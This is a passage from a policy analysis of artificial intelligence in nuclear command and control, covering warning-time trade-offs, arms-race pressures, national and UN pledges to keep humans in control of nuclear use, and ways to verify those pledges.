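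Those two effects come from different uses of AI. A better missile filter could help a president deliberate, while faster conventional targeting could push the same president to hurry. An official who asked only whether AI belonged in the warning system would overlook the pressure from faster conventional targeting.

At the 2025 workshop, some participants liked the idea of using AI to give leaders more time to decide, but others worried that leaders who received analysis faster might also decide faster. Greater confidence in a warning could also shorten the decision. A president who doubts a satellite report has a good reason to wait for radar. If software told him the report was almost certainly right, he would have less reason to wait, even if nobody had told him to hurry.

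One panellist at the 2026 roundtable argued that slowness can calm a crisis by giving diplomats and officials time to communicate and exercise restraint. Hays makes a similar point about the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, whose designers slowed the process to allow for final human oversight. He ranks resilience above speed. Leaders can wait if their warning system keeps working after damage, but a fast system that might fail at any moment encourages them to act while they still can.

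Lin thinks the answer depends on what the warning is for. AI might resolve conflicting signals sooner, or it might produce more false indications of an attack. Either effect matters most to a country with missiles that it must launch quickly or lose. If the United States gave up its silo missiles, a false alarm would be less dangerous, whether or not a machine had raised it, because there would be no need to launch those missiles on warning. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give them up. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for a prompt nuclear counterattack.

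The workshop's report therefore concludes that governments should compare AI with other ways to gain time, including changes in doctrine, reorganisation and simpler technology. Participants knew of no official American guidance on how to do this. Without it, officials could show that an AI tool saved two minutes without checking whether a change in war plans would have saved an hour.

### What is the risk of leaving a useful tool out?

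Caution can also lead to deaths if it keeps a better warning tool out of use. Horowitz describes three stages of trust in a new technology. At first, people expect too much of it and overlook its errors. In the second stage, the "trust gap", disappointments have led them to trust it too little, even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

Horowitz illustrates a trust gap with the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were technically mature when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, and the delay probably hurt the army's performance. A similar delay in adopting better nuclear warning software could lead officers to miss a false alarm that the software would have exposed. Horowitz also allows that a little distrust may be healthy here, because it guards against automation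 bias.

The comparison with rifles is limited because an army can compare rifles on a firing range and will soon correct any mistakes once it uses them in war. There are no nuclear attacks to learn from, so people may reach Horowitz's final stage for recognising missile plumes but may never reach it for judging whether an attack is under way.

Engineers could test Long's claim about false alarms by running new software alongside the present system for several years and counting the false alarms from each. Duty officers would not see the new software's output during the trial. If the new software raised fewer false alarms, leaving it out would mean accepting a measurable number of extra ones, though the trial couldn't show how either system would handle a real attack.

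Some of the clearest benefits AI could offer are in jobs far removed from the president's decision to launch. The US military continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons, looking for warning signs such as debt, drug use or security violations. Lin suggests that AI could flag worrying information for a person to review, which would strengthen human control over the weapons. Long thinks AI in logistics and maintenance might help prevent errors like those the US Air Force made in 2007 in handling nuclear weapons and components.

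Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that people who rely on a machine for years will lose the skill to work without it, and may panic if it fails. A government might introduce a tool as an optional aid and find a decade later that nobody can do the job without it. Lin's condition that the rest of the system must work without the AI therefore applies to staff as well as equipment, and an organisation can meet it only by regularly practising with the software switched off.

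### Does one country's adoption press others to follow?

According to experts at the 2025 workshop, China and the United States each assume that the other is pursuing AI for nuclear purposes, possibly to their own disadvantage. Either could act on that assumption without proof. Participants worried that a government might imagine the worst, such as an enemy connecting its warning sensors directly to its missiles. Shanahan likewise thinks that even the perception of AI in a rival's nuclear command could be destabilising.

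The case for copying a rival's software adviser is less obvious. If China gave its leaders one, American missiles would be no more vulnerable and American warning time would be no shorter. The United States might worry about the quality of Chinese decisions, but an American adviser would not improve them. The pressure to respond is much greater when AI helps one side find the other's weapons. If American software tracked China's mobile missiles, Chinese leaders could come to doubt that they could retaliate after an attack, and so find faster warning and launch more attractive.

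Horowitz expects a state's interest in automation to depend mostly on how confident it is that its forces would survive an attack. By that reasoning, North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation than the United States. Horowitz also doubts that tracking of mobile launchers will work as well as some people fear. An attacker would have to locate many launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. But a government that feared for its forces might act before it knew whether the tracking worked.

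Wolfsthal points out that restraint would be difficult. Strategists can see that threatening an enemy's missile submarines may make war more likely, but it is hard to imagine a president asking the Navy to stop getting better at finding them. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable report adds that the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy describes military adoption as a race, which makes slowing down look like losing.

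Orlando thinks competition makes it impossible to keep AI out of nuclear strategy completely, and that rivals may eventually use it in launch decisions, but doesn't recommend copying them. Lin argues that a government can keep AI out of its own riskiest tasks without waiting for other countries, and that it benefits even if they don't do the same, because its own software is then less likely to mislead it.

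Hays is less confident that restraint by one side is enough. He expects China and Russia to build increasingly sophisticated AI into their nuclear command systems, and wants the American system to be able to detect and respond to deception by those systems' AI. He also fears a feedback loop in which each country's software might report the other's precautions as new threats. Leaders on both sides could approve every step and still not see that the two programs were reacting to each other.

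## What have governments ruled out, and could it be checked?

By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised in some form that people would keep control of nuclear weapons, or had endorsed that principle. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, collects their exact words in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Some of the promises cover only the decision to use a weapon, while others also cover the information on which a leader decides, so they rule out different systems. The association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

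### The American promise and its revisions

The United States, Britain and France made the widest promise in August 2022. In a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That October, the American Nuclear Posture Review changed "human control and involvement" to a human "in the loop", and applied the promise to presidential decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

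The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, making the promise much broader than a rule that no machine may launch. How much broader depends on the word "critical", which the review does not define. A filter for false missile tracks, for example, could count as critical or routine.

The United States then tried to interest other countries in this commitment. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the State Department's first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI included nearly the same sentence, but that the published version omitted it. The sentence reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all endorsed the blueprint.

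Congress put a narrower version into the defence authorisation act for 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three things to protect: the way weapons function, the checks that a command message is genuine, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. The message checks would matter for any automatic system, because it would need valid launch codes from somewhere.

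The section contains no equivalent of "informing", and it supports using AI in early-warning networks if the government takes care. A machine could therefore take over all of attack assessment without violating the requirement for human action in execution. The section also uses "should not" rather than "must not", and requires no tests, reports to Congress or penalties. Encode, the advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorisation stays under human control. That description goes further than the text, which protects human action in carrying out a president's decision and assumes that the president has made one.

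The Trump administration has not replaced the 2022 review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not expect to conduct a formal review and that the first Trump administration's declaratory policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. Declaratory policy mainly covers when the United States might use nuclear weapons, so Colby was not withdrawing the promise about human control. But that promise still rested on a document from the Biden administration, whose nuclear policy the Pentagon's new leaders did not favor.

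The administration's report to the 2026 NPT review conference cleared up much of the doubt. Under its wording, a person stays in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president and for carrying out a decision to start or end nuclear use. The report drops the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". This could strengthen the promise, because officials can no longer exempt a task by calling it uncritical. It could also weaken it, because one officer somewhere in the informing process might now be enough, whereas the 2022 wording required a person at every critical action.

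Kimball quotes Admiral Correll telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission and helped it interpret vast data streams. If any of that data is used in attack assessments, software already helps inform the president. Whether the United States is keeping its promise then depends on what people do with the software's output.

### Britain, France, Russia and the others

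Britain also promised in its June 2022 defence AI strategy that, whatever use it makes of AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The word "political" suggests that an elected leader, not just an officer, must be in charge. France has relied on the joint wording and cited it again in its report to the 2026 conference.

Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considers human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, and that a human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. In the same document, it opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia promises that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons",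 under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. Kimball quotes a further line in which Russia calls this approach "an immutable constant" despite technological progress.

That wording would fit Perimeter if duty officers still launch the command rockets. It might also fit a version without the officers, because Russia could argue that its leaders exercised their judgement when they switched the system on. The statement therefore doesn't establish whether a person still has to launch the rockets.

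In a November 2025 white paper, China said it was essential that people "take the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems remain under human control. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a government can hold an official responsible after a machine has acted. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan has said it supports human control over nuclear use and wants all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. The association lists no comparable statement from Israel or North Korea.

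### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary echoed this wording, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE (2024). It was the two countries' first joint step of this kind on AI and nuclear weapons. But their nuclear arms talks had stalled, and their first formal talks on AI, that May, were not thought to have covered nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp, who had earlier argued for such a statement, write that much work remains.

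Donald Trump and Xi reached a different understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it to CNBC on 20 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

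The 2026 understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, but it requires less of the person. Being "involved" in a decision may mean only having started the software, whereas control includes the power to refuse. Bessent spoke of military decisions that the AI "makes". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Without a text, the two governments may understand their agreement differently. The 2024 wording still stands, as neither VOA nor The Straits Times reports that anyone withdrew it.

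A variant of the automatic mode proposed by Lowther and McGiffin shows how much the wording matters. In this variant, a president stores a response and switches the system on. If the software then detects an attack, it authorises the response without consulting anyone, but missile crews still check the codes and turn their keys.

| Promise | Key words | Would it rule this system out? |
|---|---|---|
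| US posture review, 2022 | Human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Yes, because nobody has to confirm the warning |
| US law, section 1638 | "Positive human actions in execution" | Arguably not, because the crews act |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human in the loop "in all cases" | Probably |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "Human control over the decision" | Depends on whether a stored decision counts |
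| Russian report, 2026 | Human judgement has a "decisive role" | Depends on whether activation counts |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | "A human being involved" | Arguably not |

Most of the doubtful cases involve decisions made in advance. Britain's letters of last resort show that a government can regard such a decision as political control, and a defender of the automatic mode could say the same about a president's stored choice. The two cases differ because a submarine captain has to conclude that an attack has happened before opening the letter. A promise that a person must confirm the attack at the time would remove most of this ambiguity. The word "informing" in the American statement comes closest to such a promise.

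### The United Nations resolution

In 2025 Mexico put the first resolution on AI in nuclear command to the UN General Assembly. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that confirm this, explain how it is implemented, and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States would also report these measures to "relevant forums", but only voluntarily and as far as national security allows.

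The resolution's demand covers whole command systems, including communications, so it is in some ways broader than the American promise. But the resolution is not legally binding, and it does not define control or oversight. Whether a program that drafts strike options for a general meets the demand might depend on how closely someone supervises the drafting.

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The eight opponents were Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The ninth opponent was the Central African Republic (United Nations,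 *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) sets out their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered only some of the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and overlooked how much states differ in managing their command systems and in what they disclose.

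The Western objection is accurate about the text, which mentions benefits for disarmament but none for warning or communications. But it is a weak reason to reject a demand that the three governments say they already meet. France and Britain voted against a resolution whose preamble quotes their own promise with approval. Mennesson and Harjani suggest a better explanation, that nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid creating even non-binding expectations about their behaviour. States that had already made a promise probably objected mainly to being asked to explain how they carry it out.

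A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government plans to automate a launch, and better evidence that it doesn't want outsiders asking about its command system. The American delegation did complain more broadly about "a global governance regime" for AI, but it was explaining its vote against a separate resolution on military AI in general. It had voted for an earlier version of that resolution in 2024.

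The separate resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend. Many participants insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that most of the discussion was about conventional war. Russia's representative rejected any binding measure, and participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

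The nuclear resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for its 2026 session. It is unclear from public reports whether the Assembly has voted on a successor resolution. In June 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that people, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

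### The 2026 treaty conference

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 could have turned the separate promises into a shared text. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, describe unusually broad early support for a statement that people must retain control over nuclear command. Supporters included the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries), Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia stressed that no state may delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia called the statement unnecessary, and the drafters removed it.

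Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip, but the evidence for this is weak for most of them. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts, and the United States had just repeated its promise in its national report. Even Russia affirmed the principle in its report for the same conference, while refusing a sentence that others could hold it to.

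The sentence would have had no effect anyway, because the conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* describes the cause, which was unrelated to AI. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it.

At a meeting in early December 2026 to review the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 countries called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned against AI in nuclear command, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). The nine nuclear-armed states did not attend.

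### Why a promise about software is hard to verify

Arms control has mostly dealt with objects that one side can count from a distance. Kimball proposes a freeze on strategic missile launchers and bombers partly because countries could verify it with intelligence satellites and other remote methods. Those methods wouldn't work for a freeze on automation, because a bunker full of computers looks the same from space whether the software summarises data for an officer or can authorise a strike. Technicians could also replace one program with the other in minutes.

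Inspectors inside the bunker would do better, but they would need to see more than the software's code. Whether a person is in the loop also depends on who holds the launch codes, what the written procedure requires, and whether someone can change a setting in a crisis. A state would be reluctant to show a rival any of this, because the rival could use it to fool the warning software or block an order. Schwartz and Horowitz found the same obstacle facing a state that wants to prove its retaliation is automatic.

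No international body is set up to check these commitments. The UN General Assembly has created a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which will meet between January 2027 and September 2029. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists the group's suggested topics, which run from removing warheads to converting nuclear material and facilities, and do not include command software. The group might still be useful later, since it will study how inspectors can confirm facts about secret objects without learning how those objects work.

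### Declarations and domestic law

A declaration proves nothing by itself, but a specific one is easier to disprove than a vague one. A promise to keep "a human in the loop" is compatible with almost any arrangement that includes a person. A government could instead declare that no software can produce a valid launch code, that an officer must assess the raw sensor data before any attack warning reaches the leader, and that only the head of government may change these rules. A leaked document, a defector or an ordinary procurement notice could then contradict that declaration.

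The Defense Innovation Unit's public request for threat-tracking software shows how this might work in the United States. The software would have to produce alerts that an automated process can use as well as a human analyst. A member of Congress could ask whether those alerts will ever enter an attack assessment and, if so, who has to approve them. Other nuclear-armed states publish much less, so the same method would reveal more about the United States than about China or Russia.

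Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and the precautions they take. The United States set a small precedent at the 2026 conference, where it told delegates that it had released a national report and held a voluntary side event to discuss it. Questions from other governments can clarify what a report means, for example whether "informing" includes the software that filters satellite data, but they can't establish that the report is true.

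Domestic law binds a government more firmly than a policy paper because the next president can't repeal a law alone. Congress could go well beyond Section 1638. It could forbid spending on any system that can transmit a launch order without a new human decision, require a report whenever STRATCOM gives software a new role in warning or advice, and let auditors with security clearances examine the results. The GAO audit of the missile-warning satellites shows that outsiders with access can publish useful criticism of a sensitive programme without revealing how it works.

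Such a law would mainly reassure Americans. Chinese officials could still doubt that the US military obeyed it, just as American officials would doubt a Chinese law that no independent court or legislature enforced. Kimball considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them, and wants international agreements as well as legislation.

### Certification and test records

Certification would make a named official responsible for confirming that a system meets stated conditions before it enters service. The most useful conditions would be physical, such as Kimball's proposed requirement that AI used for early warning have no physical connection to launch authority. An inspector can check this by tracing cables and finding out which machines hold launch codes, which is far easier than predicting everything a large program might do. Physical separation also protects against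 faults nobody foresaw. However, a false warning reported with high confidence could still persuade a president, since people would relay it.

Kimball would also keep AI out of choosing targets for nuclear war plans and adapting those plans during a war. The United States would be giving something up, because STRATCOM's leaders have wanted AI to help them produce new options faster. Governments have given up very little with their promises so far, as none has announced a plan that those promises would clearly forbid. A rival would therefore learn less from these promises than from a state giving up a tool it wanted.

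Test records could support a certificate if they included the failures as well as the successes, the software version, and the source of the test data. A small number of tests would be weak evidence. Suppose a command runs 20 exercises, each with a convincing false warning, and its officers reject all 20 warnings. Officers who would accept one such warning in ten would still reject all 20 about 12 per cent of the time.

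The certificate must also apply to the software that is running. One way to check this is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and someone who sees only the fingerprint can't in practice reconstruct the file. A government could record the fingerprint of the version it tested, and an inspector could later compute the fingerprint of the installed version and compare the two. A match would show that nobody had altered the program since it was tested. It wouldn't show that the tests were good, or that no second program was running in another building. Every update would need new tests and a new fingerprint.

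The most detailed American proposal for testing is the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a memo by a policy fellow. It would have STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains American warheads write a common method for assessing AI. Three kinds of test would be central:

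- **False output.** Engineers would measure how often a model presents invented content as fact, using realistic and if necessary secret data.
- **People and software together.** Operators would use the system in conditions close to real service, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.
- **Attack.** Specialists would try to corrupt or mislead the software, and observe how both it and its operators responded.

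The Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM would then apply the method. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior officials that oversees the arsenal, or one of its subcommittees.

Testing people and software together is the proposal's best feature, because the American promise depends on what people contribute, and testing the software alone can't measure that. The emphasis on invented content suits language models better than the filters and tracking software now closest to service. The worst error those tools can make is to miss a missile. The memo also sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to reject a system that performs badly. STRATCOM would help write and apply the rules, then use the software. An assessor outside the chain of command, reporting to Congress as well as the Pentagon, would have less reason to approve a tool STRATCOM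 wanted.

Even a much tougher version would leave foreign governments uninformed, because the results would be secret. The United States could share the method without the results. China and Russia could then at least see which failures American officials were looking for, and might adopt the same tests for their own safety.

### Incident channels

Governments that can't verify each other's software can still limit the damage when it fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* describes measures such as crisis hotlines and notices of missile launches, which are less formal than arms control and aim to prevent an accidental war. A government could use a similar channel for AI to tell another that its warning program had raised a false alarm and that its bomber crews had started their engines only as a precaution.

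A government preparing a real attack would send the same message, so the receiver needs something to check it against, such as bombers that stay on the ground or radars that show no missiles. The message also has to reach the people who judge the warning, which Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch failed to do.

After an incident, the two sides could exchange short accounts of what the software reported, which person caught the error and how long that took. Each government could leave out technical details an attacker would want. A single account would be easy to falsify, but over several years the accounts would give each side some evidence of whether people on the other side were catching the software's errors.
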